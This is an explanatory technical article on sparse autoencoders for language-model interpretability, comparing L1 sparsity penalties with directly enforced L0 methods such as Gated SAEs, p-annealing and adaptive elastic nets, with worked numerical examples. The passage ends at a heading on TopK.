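# Sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders: L1 versus directly enforced L0 and the effect on interpretability

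## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its sparsity is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that a person can see what the larger network is representing at that moment. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

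Training an SAE only to reproduce its input accurately does not make it use few directions. The training also needs a constraint that favors sparsity, which can be a penalty on the total strength of the active directions (L1), or a limit or penalty on their number (L0). Controlling the number of active directions does not ensure that the SAE learns the right ones. An SAE could use exactly 50 directions on every input even if none of them matched anything in the network.

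### Neurons, features and superposition

Interpreting a neural network one neuron at a time often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

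The best-known explanation for the polysemanticity observed in networks is superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call one hypothesised cause in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It assumes that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Under superposition, the network uses these additional directions, so its features overlap somewhat.

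Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained one network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, with some interference between them.

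A two-dimensional example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active at strength 1. Its own direction gives a reading of 1, the two neighbouring directions give 0.31, and the two far ones give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. The replacement step is a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks. If two features 144 degrees apart are active together, however, each nearly cancels the other. Both readings become zero after the subtraction and ReLU, while the direction between them gives 0.31 although its feature is absent. If features are rarely active, such overlaps are even rarer. The example also suggests where polysemantic neurons could come from. A neuron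 here is one axis of the plane, and because that axis is at a slant to most of the five directions, several features change its value.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and the question has since become more disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. He attributed most of the remaining oddities to related offshoots, such as a neuron that detected "iy" and grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind,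 called this "not a significant update" to the big picture and thought the standard for a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The Hindustan Times reported that Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. Cammarata grants that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and on what one counts as one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's follow-up by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have either a single function or a dominant one, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. These audits are only indirect evidence about many SAEs, because they examine neurons, whereas many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that a language model passes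 from layer to layer, where the individual coordinates were never the natural units. Readable neurons would weaken the case for training SAEs at all, but would not settle which kind of sparsity pressure makes a better one.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sums of feature directions, the problem is to recover the directions when only the sums are visible. An SAE attempts this with two layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the original design, the ReLU SAE. Written out latent by latent, it computes

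$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + c_i\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The first line is the encoder, which takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and produces a list $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent. The encoder takes the dot product of the input with the latent's encoder direction $w_i$, and the maximum with zero is the ReLU. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own decoder direction $v_i$ and adds up the results to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset common to all inputs, and the encoder bias $c_i$ raises or lowers the threshold for a latent to become active. A latent is part of the SAE, whereas a feature is something in the network under study, so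 a given latent may not match any feature.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by the sparsity coefficient λ. The standard recipe, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes it, also holds the decoder directions to a fixed length. Without this constraint, halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

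In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation vector has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, and each latent has an encoder bias of −0.5. The input is (2, 1).

- The encoder's readings along the three directions are 2, 1 and −0.4.
- After the bias they are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.9, and after the ReLU, $z$ = (1.5, 0.5, 0).
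- The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5).
- The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the latents sum to 2.

With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Setting the biases to zero would give $z$ = (2, 1, 0), a perfect reconstruction, and a loss of only 0.3, so training would move in that direction. With λ = 1, the first version has the lower loss despite its reconstruction error: 2.5, compared with 3 for the perfect reconstruction. Both versions have two active latents, so on this input raising λ shifts the minimum loss towards weaker latents without reducing how many are active.

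### Counting latents and adding them up

L0 is the number of nonzero latents. L1 is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which for an SAE is just their sum, since the ReLU removes negatives. For the latent vector (0, 3, 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5), L0 is 3 and L1 is 5. Halving every entry leaves L0 at 3 but lowers L1 to 2.5. The vector (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same L1 as the first vector but an L0 of 1. An SAE's reported L0 is normally the average over many inputs, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 may use 20 latents on one word and 100 on another.

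People care about L0 because a short list of active latents makes an activation readable. But ordinary gradient descent cannot reduce it. Gradient descent calculates how much the loss would change if a weight moved slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Lowering a latent from 1.5 to 1.4, or from 0.02 to 0.01, leaves the number of active latents unchanged. That number changes only when a latent reaches or leaves zero, so its slope is zero everywhere else and gives no direction for training to follow. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since for a single input there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 latents out of 100.

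The L1 penalty has a constant slope of λ for any active latent, however weak. This constant slope also produces exact zeros. Suppose a latent is off, and let *a* be the amount of unexplained activation along its direction. Switching the latent on reduces the squared error at an initial rate of 2*a* and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so it stays off unless 2*a* is greater than λ. A penalty on the squares of the activations has a slope of zero at zero, so any positive *a* would switch the latent on, and many latents would end up slightly active. However, L1 also pulls down strong activations along with weak ones, an effect called shrinkage.

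L1 penalties were used to produce sparsity before SAEs existed. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, a form of regression in which a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero. The same year, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their work on sparse coding, which learns a dictionary of small image patterns such that a few of them add up to any given patch of a photograph. The absolute value was one of the penalties they tried. Under certain conditions, minimising L1 is guaranteed to find the solution with the smallest L0, but those guarantees assume that the dictionary is known in advance. An SAE has to learn its dictionary as well, and it computes its latents in a single pass through the encoder, whereas sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. The L1 penalty had therefore worked well on related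 problems, but there was no proof that it would work for SAEs.

Two groups applied the method to language models in autumn 2023. Huben and colleagues released their preprint in September. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer language model. Their SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. A year later, Gao and colleagues called L1 an imperfect approximation of L0, and much of the work since then has gone into designs that act directly on L0: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

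### How researchers score an SAE

The simplest score for a reconstruction is its squared error. This error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. A score of 0 then means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means one no better than the baseline.

A small error can still do damage if it falls on something the network relies on. Loss recovered tests for this by putting the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the original activation and letting the model carry on. The yardstick is the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Karvonen and colleagues give the formula as

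$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. With made-up values of 3.0, 3.3 and 12 respectively, the score is 8.7 / 9, or about 97%.

A high score on this scale can be misleading, because replacing the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. But with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure gives a much better sense of how much the SAE degrades the model.

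Reconstruction gets easier as more latents become active, so an error figure means little without its L0. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot error, or loss recovered, against L0. On this sparsity–reconstruction curve, one method beats another if it has lower error at the same L0. An L1 penalty sets L0 only indirectly, through the choice of λ, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between trained SAEs to compare methods at an L0 of exactly 128. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, because many other scores also change with sparsity, and a method can look better simply because it was tested at a different L0.

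Both teams point out the same flaw in the curve. An SAE with unlimited latents, one for every possible activation, would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing because it would amount to a lookup table. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. Checking whether the latents are the right ones requires a different kind of test. For language models, researchers rely on indirect tests because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

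One of them is k-sparse probing. The researcher picks a known concept, such as positive sentiment, collects texts with and without it, and finds the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups. A simple linear classifier uses those latents to predict whether the concept is present, and its accuracy is the score. Karvonen and colleagues test *k* at 1, 2 and 5 but focus on 1, because one latent per concept is ideal for a human reader. Gao and colleagues use a similar test on 61 classification tasks, trying every latent in turn and keeping the best. The weakness, as they acknowledge, is that the researcher decides beforehand which concepts the network should have. An SAE would get no credit for finding real features that the researcher didn't expect.

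Automated interpretability scoring starts from the latents, so no one has to name the concepts in advance. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then gets a new mix of activating and random texts and uses only the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's score. However, a latent can score well even when its description is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite an example from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used an earlier version of the method to score a language model's own neurons. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered the cases where the neuron was active (high recall), even though it also covered many where the neuron was inactive (low precision). Karvonen and colleagues add that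 this kind of scoring often doesn't clearly distinguish one SAE design from another, which limits its use for comparing L1 penalties with directly enforced L0.

The indirect tests can also disagree. When Gao and colleagues let more latents be active at once, explanations based on simple word patterns fitted the latents less well, but the probes for known concepts improved up to a point. So which sparsity level looks best depends partly on which test one trusts.

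## How an L1 penalty shrinks activations without counting them

L1 and L0 penalties differ even with a single latent, where the best activation under each has a short formula. Many of L1's problems in larger SAEs follow from the L1 formula, and the rest come from latents whose directions overlap.

### Soft and hard thresholding

Suppose an SAE has one latent, its decoder direction has length 1, and the input contains that direction at strength $m$. If the latent's activation is $z$, the squared error is $(m-z)^2$, and the loss with an L1 penalty is

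$$(m - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

The slope of this loss is $-2(m - z) + \lambda$, which reaches zero at $z = m - \lambda/2$. An activation cannot be negative, so when $m$ is below $\lambda/2$ the best value is zero. The solution is therefore

$$z_{\text{L1}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \lambda/2\bigr).$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It sets every strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero and lowers every other strength by $\lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, where the loss is lowest at an activation of 1/2 even though the SAE could reconstruct the input perfectly.

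An L0 penalty adds a flat λ whenever the latent is active, whatever its strength. If the latent is on, its best activation is $m$ itself, because a lower value would add error and save nothing. The loss is then λ. If the latent is off, the loss is $m^2$. So the latent should be on only when $m^2$ is greater than λ:

$$z_{\text{L0}} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m^2 > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

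This is hard thresholding, and it leaves the surviving strengths alone.

When several latents are orthogonal, the same formulas apply to each one separately. The table shows an input with three directions at strengths 3, 1 and 0.4.

| True strength | L1 penalty, λ = 1 | L0 penalty, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Active latents | 2 | 2 |

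These two values of λ give the same cut-off, 0.5, so both penalties keep the same two latents. The dropped latent accounts for 0.16 of the error in each column, and the other 0.5 in the L1 column comes from shrinkage. Shrinkage also changes the ratio between the two remaining activations from 3:1 to 5:1, so a researcher who reads activations as a measure of how strongly each concept is present would overestimate the relative difference. It can also worsen the language model's predictions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that underestimated strengths systematically distort the reconstruction and can lower loss recovered.

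### Why duplicates cost nothing extra

In that example L1 selected the same latents as L0, so its only fault was the shrinkage. L1 and L0 can favor different latents when decoder directions are not at right angles. In the extreme case, several latents share the same direction. Three such latents active at 2 each give the same reconstruction as one active at 6. The L1 penalty is 6λ either way, while an L0 penalty would be 3λ for the three latents and λ for the one. The L1 loss therefore does not push training to merge the duplicates, which leaves a person with three latents to interpret instead of one.

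L1 still tends to reduce the number of active latents. When every decoder direction has length 1, the sum of the activations is the length of a path from the origin to the reconstruction (leaving out the common offset), with one step along each active direction. A single latent aligned with a vector of length 6 can build it with an activation of 6. Two latents that each point 45 degrees away from the vector, on opposite sides, both need an activation of 4.24, for a total of 8.49. If they point only 10 degrees away, the total is 6.09. L1 therefore strongly discourages indirect paths but barely discourages using several latents that point in nearly the same direction. Indirect paths take more steps than straight ones, so the number of active latents usually falls as λ rises, but only as a by-product of shortening the path.

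An L1 penalty can sometimes turn on an extra latent whose feature is absent from the input. Suppose three latents have the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the input is (3, 3, 0), which contains the first two features at strength 3 and does not contain the third. Under an L0 penalty with λ = 0.25, the best solution has only the first two latents on, both at 3. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 1, the best solution has all three on, at roughly 2.29, 2.29 and 0.36. The third direction partly overlaps the other two, so using it a little reduces the sum of the activations by more than it adds to the error.

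The classical guarantees for L1 exclude this case because they require that the inactive directions not be too correlated with the active ones (the irrepresentability condition). *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that the large dictionaries used for language models necessarily violate this condition. The worked example describes the best possible code for a fixed dictionary, which a one-layer encoder only approximates. It therefore shows a pressure on training but doesn't predict what any particular SAE will do.

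### The decoder loophole and the choice of λ

The path-length picture holds only because the standard recipe fixes the length of the decoder directions, which stops training from evading the penalty by lengthening them. The alternative is to let the lengths vary and include them in the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \,\lVert v_i \rVert_2$$

When each activation is weighted by its decoder length, halving $z_i$ and doubling $v_i$ leaves the penalty unchanged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use this weighting in *Sparse but Wrong* to penalize their JumpReLU SAEs, which have a learned threshold for each latent.

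Closing the loophole gives λ a stable effect, but λ still doesn't directly set the number of active latents. For the strengths 3, 1 and 0.4, soft thresholding keeps three latents active when λ is below 0.8, two when it is between 0.8 and 2, one when it is between 2 and 6, and none above 6. Predicting L0 from λ therefore requires knowing the strengths beforehand, but these are what the SAE is trained to find. The SAE also learns its dictionary under the penalty, so changing λ alters the learned directions as well as the cut-off.

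The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If a researcher doubles that scale, the three strengths become 6, 2 and 0.8. With λ still at 1, the cut-off remains 0.5, so all three latents stay on. A value of λ that suits one layer or model may therefore be useless for another, which is one reason to normalise activations before training, as Chaudhry and colleagues do. Even with normalised activations, they tried five values of λ, from 0.0005 to 0.05, for their plain L1 SAEs on one small model.

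The relationship between λ and L0 can be loose. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that compresses 32 synthetic features into eight numbers, with each feature active on 5% of inputs. As λ rose from 0.003 to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, L0 fell from 14.7 to 10.7, 7.9 and 4.4. A 33-fold increase in λ cut the number of active latents by a factor of about 3.3, and the last L0 value could not have been predicted from the first two. In *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic-data benchmark for SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe the link between λ and L0 as "nonlinear and model-dependent".

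### How much of the damage is shrinkage?

Correcting the activations after training would be enough if shrinkage were the only problem with L1. Gao and colleagues tested such a correction. They used a trained SAE's encoder to select the active latents for an input, then kept that selection and the decoder fixed while they searched for the nonnegative activations that minimised reconstruction error. In SAEs trained with L1, this refinement raised the activations on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents and need no penalty, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction.

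Refinement noticeably improved both kinds of SAE, in reconstruction error and in the language model's next-token predictions, but it closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK. Refinement changes only the strengths of latents that are already active, so the rest of the gap must come from the choice of active latents or from the dictionary itself. The diagonal shortcut example suggests how the choice of latents could contribute. Refinement would set the unneeded third latent to zero, but in a comparison at equal L0, that latent has already taken a place that a useful one could have had.

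Bal repeated the test on his toy network in July 2026, using an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE that both had an L0 of about 4. Refinement raised the L1 activations by 22.5% and lowered the TopK activations by 0.05%. It closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap, so shrinkage explains most of the lost accuracy in this small setting. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose SAEs had to learn far larger dictionaries from real activations and so had many more possible sources of error.

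Even in the toy network, however, an SAE could reconstruct well after refinement without having the right latents. Bal knew the true feature directions, and he counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The toy network represented 22 of its 32 features well. At an L0 of about 4, the TopK SAEs recovered all 22, and the L1 SAEs recovered 77% of them on average over three training runs. Refinement cannot change that figure because it does not change the decoder.

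### Correcting or sparing the strengths

The simplest repair is to rescale the latents after training. According to Gao and colleagues, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2024 to fine-tune one scaling factor per latent. A single factor can correct a latent's average strength but generally not its strength on each input, because soft thresholding subtracts a constant. Suppose a latent should be active at 3 on some inputs and at 1 equally often on others, and L1 has reduced these to 2.5 and 0.5. Restoring them would require factors of 1.2 and 2. The best single factor is about 1.23, which gives 3.08 and 0.62. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that training under an L1 penalty may produce poor encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling doesn't change. They report evidence that this happens in practice.

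Their own repair, the Gated SAE, keeps the penalty away from the strengths during training. An ordinary encoder does two jobs with one number, since whether the number is above zero determines if the latent is on, and its size determines how strongly. The penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. A Gated SAE computes two readings per latent, a gate reading $\pi_i$ and a magnitude reading $\mu_i$, and combines them:

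$$z_i = \begin{cases} \max(0, \mu_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With gate readings of 2.5, 0.5 and −0.1, and magnitude readings of 3, 1 and 0.4, the output is 3, 1 and 0, which is the hard-thresholding solution from the table.

The gate's output jumps from off to on, so gradient descent cannot train it, for the same reason that it cannot reduce L0 directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train the gate readings directly, through two extra terms in the loss:

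$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \max(0,\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\max(0,\pi)) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on only the positive gate readings. This penalty alone would push every gate shut, so the third term penalizes poor reconstruction when a copy of the decoder decodes those same readings. The copy is frozen, so this term cannot change the decoder's weights. The real decoder learns only from the first term, which uses the unshrunken strengths.

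The two readings share an encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias, so the design adds two numbers per latent. This sharing makes a Gated SAE mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU activation, although the training method is different. The third loss term increases the compute for each training step by about 50%. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary L1 SAEs 50% more latents.

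"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated SAEs with L1 baseline SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, using several sites in each of the two larger models. Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered at the same L0 at every site, and in typical settings they needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The paper measures shrinkage by finding the single number that minimises the error when all of an SAE's reconstructions are divided by it. A value of 1 means no bias, and a lower value means shrinkage. The paper reports that Gated SAEs solve the shrinkage problem by this measure, and that human raters found the Gated SAEs' latents about as interpretable as those of the L1 baseline.

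A Gated SAE still chooses its latents with an L1 penalty. The second and third loss terms amount to training a small L1 SAE just to operate the gates, so duplicate latents still do not increase the penalty, and λ still has to be found by trial. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) later reports a version whose L1 penalty does not change when activations shrink and decoder directions grow, and whose third term no longer freezes the decoder. Its trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was similar to the original's, but it did not need resampling, which reinitialises dead latents during training.

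### Changing the shape of the penalty

Another way to reduce shrinkage is to keep a single encoder reading and bend the penalty so that it pulls less on strong latents. This is the idea behind p-annealing, which Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on models that play chess and Othello. It replaces the sum of activations with a sum of powers:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p}$$

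At $p = 1$, the sum of the activations, each raised to the power $p$, is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, each positive activation's term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. Training starts at $p = 1$ and gradually lowers $p$.

At $p = 1$, one latent at 6 and three duplicates at 2 each have the same total penalty, 6λ. At $p = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.45λ for the single latent and 4.24λ for the duplicates. At $p = 0.2$, the penalties are 1.43λ and 3.45λ, a ratio of 2.4, which is closer to the ratio of 3 that a true count would give. Shrinkage also falls, because the slope of the penalty now depends on activation strength. At $p = 0.5$, the slope is λ for a latent at 0.25 but only 0.29λ for a latent at 3.

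The p-annealing schedule has to be gradual because, for any $p$ below 1, the slope of the penalty grows without limit as an activation approaches zero. A latent that is off can then never switch on by small steps, however much unexplained activation lies along its direction. Starting with L1, whose slope at zero is finite, gives latents a chance to find useful directions before the slope steepens. But λ still has to be tuned, and $p$ never reaches zero, so p-annealing approximates a fixed penalty for each active latent without setting how many are active.

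### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod's 2026 fix is also meant to address a second problem, which they call feature starvation. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on every input, its activation is always zero. The ReLU's slope is also zero for negative values, so gradient descent cannot revive the latent, and it is dead. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this happens because training with L1 requires the encoder to do a task it can't perform, rather than because of bad luck in training or a lack of varied data, the usual explanations.

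Chaudhry and colleagues consider decoder directions that are nearly parallel. If two latents have directions 10 degrees apart and an input of length 3 lies along the first, the best L1 code with λ = 1 is (2.5, 0). If the input lies along the second, the best code is (0, 2.5). The two inputs are only 0.52 apart, but their codes are 3.54 apart, almost seven times as far. This switch becomes more abrupt as the directions get closer. A single layer followed by a ReLU can reproduce such switches only with very large weights, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training tends instead to push the latents involved below zero, where they stay.

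Their design, the adaptive elastic net SAE, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert_2^2.$$

The last term, a penalty on squared activations, keeps small changes in the input from causing arbitrarily large changes in the best code. The guarantee is loose in practice. With $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, the value used for the largest model, it allows the code to move up to 35 times as far as the input.

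The weights $w_i$ reduce shrinkage in highly active latents by penalizing them less, and they penalize rarely active latents more. The method keeps a running average of each latent's activation during training and compares it with a reference, the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents. In the main experiments, the weight is roughly the square root of the ratio of the reference to the latent's own average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. A latent with a quarter of the reference average gets a weight of 2, and one with four times the reference average gets a weight of 0.5. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps so that latents that happen to start with low activations are not suppressed immediately.

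The running average includes inputs on which a latent is off, so a latent for a rare concept can have a low average even if it is strongly active when the concept appears. The formula would penalise such a latent heavily, which is a concern for interpretability because rare concepts are often the interesting ones. However, the paper's discussion of its results describes frequently active latents as facing the heavier penalty. This contradicts the formula, so the proposed explanation for the results is in doubt even if the measurements are sound.

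The squared term can also increase the number of active latents. One latent at 6 adds 36 to that term, while three duplicates at 2 add only 12. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so the elastic net penalty is slightly lower for the duplicates. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that too large a $\lambda_2$ makes the code dense and hard to interpret, and their SAEs with an unweighted L1 penalty plus a squared penalty had an L0 above 200.

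The next table compares the adaptive elastic net (AEN) with TopK on two language models. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, so higher is better.

| Model and target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
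| Pythia 70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

AEN had fewer dead latents in five of the six comparisons but worse reconstruction in all six. It did better on both measures in a synthetic test with highly correlated directions. At an L0 of about 32 in that test, 41% of its latents were dead, compared with 96.5% for TopK, and its explained variance was 0.665, compared with 0.547.

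However, the TopK baseline was weak because Chaudhry and colleagues trained it without the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. With that loss, and with the encoder and decoder initialized to match, only 7% of the latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents. The table therefore shows that AEN depends less on such measures to keep its latents alive, but not that it keeps more of them alive than normally trained TopK.

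The new weights also did not eliminate shrinkage on real activations. At an L0 of 128, the total size of AEN's reconstructions was 87.6% of the original, compared with 95.4% for TopK. Plain L1 SAEs on Pythia 70M lost up to about 25% of the magnitude, but at an L0 of about 22, which is too far from 128 to tell how much of the improvement over plain L1 comes from the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues leave human interpretability for future work and note that $\lambda_1$ still needs tuning to reach a chosen L0. On Llama, their runs with L0 targets of 32 and 64 reached 34.5 and 68.8.

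### When L1 finds the right count anyway

However, some people who train L1 SAEs on toy models report that L0 tends to settle near the true L0, the average number of features actually active per input, for almost any sensible λ. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot a similar plateau for JumpReLU SAEs on data with a true L0 of 11, but they did not test L1 SAEs.

Soft thresholding is a likely explanation. Suppose an input consists of two orthogonal features with strengths 3 and 1. Any λ between 0 and 2 then leaves exactly two latents on. Features in toy data are often either absent or clearly present, so a wide range of cut-offs separates the two. Raising λ within that range still shrinks the activations, so an SAE with the right L0 can underestimate the features' strengths.

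Without such a gap, we have little reason to expect a plateau. In Bal's toy data, an active feature can have any strength between 0 and 1, including values close to zero, and the network squeezes the features into so few dimensions that they overlap heavily. An average input has about 1.6 active features, but L0 fell steadily across his whole range of λ and was still 4.4 at the end. Language models may well resemble this case more than the one with a gap, since their activations contain many weak signals. Nobody can check this directly, because the true L0 of a language model is unknown.

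Where L0 does not settle by itself, software can steer it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed L1 SAEs with specific L0 values for *SynthSAEBench*, so they built a feedback controller that works much like a thermostat. After each batch of training data it updates a smoothed estimate of the current L0 and compares it with the target. If L0 is too high, the controller multiplies λ by slightly more than 1, and if L0 is too low, by slightly less. The size of the adjustment is

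$$\Delta = 0.0003 \times g \times \tanh\left(10 \times \frac{\lvert \text{L0} - \text{target} \rvert}{\text{target}}\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, which caps the change at 0.03% per batch. At that rate λ takes about 2,300 batches to double, or about 1% of a training run of roughly 195,000 batches. The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target. Without that reduction the controller would tend to overshoot, because L0 lags behind changes in λ.

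For L1 SAEs, λ rises linearly over the first third of training, and then the controller takes over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this controller to train SAEs at targets between 15 and 45. Their L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as λ rose gradually at the start, which is evidence, at least on synthetic data, that an L1 penalty doesn't inevitably cause them. When the features' strengths varied widely, the L1 SAEs matched the true feature directions better than the other designs they tested, a result they could not explain.

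### What it means that L1 does not control L0

An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly. No formula converts a chosen λ into an L0 before training, and the penalty does not distinguish between one active latent and several whose activations add up to the same total. An L1 SAE can still be trained to a chosen average L0. A series of trial runs with different values of λ will get close, and a controller that adjusts λ during training can do it in one run. The controller fixes only the average, so individual inputs can still use many more or many fewer latents.

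A more serious problem is that λ sets both the sparsity and the shrinkage. A researcher who wants fewer active latents has to raise λ, which also weakens the latents that remain active, and a controller that adjusts λ automatically has the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that it is sometimes better to train with a low λ and then discard the weaker latents with a TopK or JumpReLU rule. This can give a better reconstruction than training with a higher λ that reaches a similar L0.

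Controlling L0 precisely does not make the latents correct. In Bal's toy network, TopK SAEs with an L0 of exactly 9 recovered only 23% of the well-represented features, the same share as L1 SAEs whose L0 had drifted to 10.7. Both methods recovered more features as L0 fell towards the true value, but TopK clearly recovered more than L1 only at an L0 of about 4.

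## Fixing the number of active latents with TopK and BatchTopK

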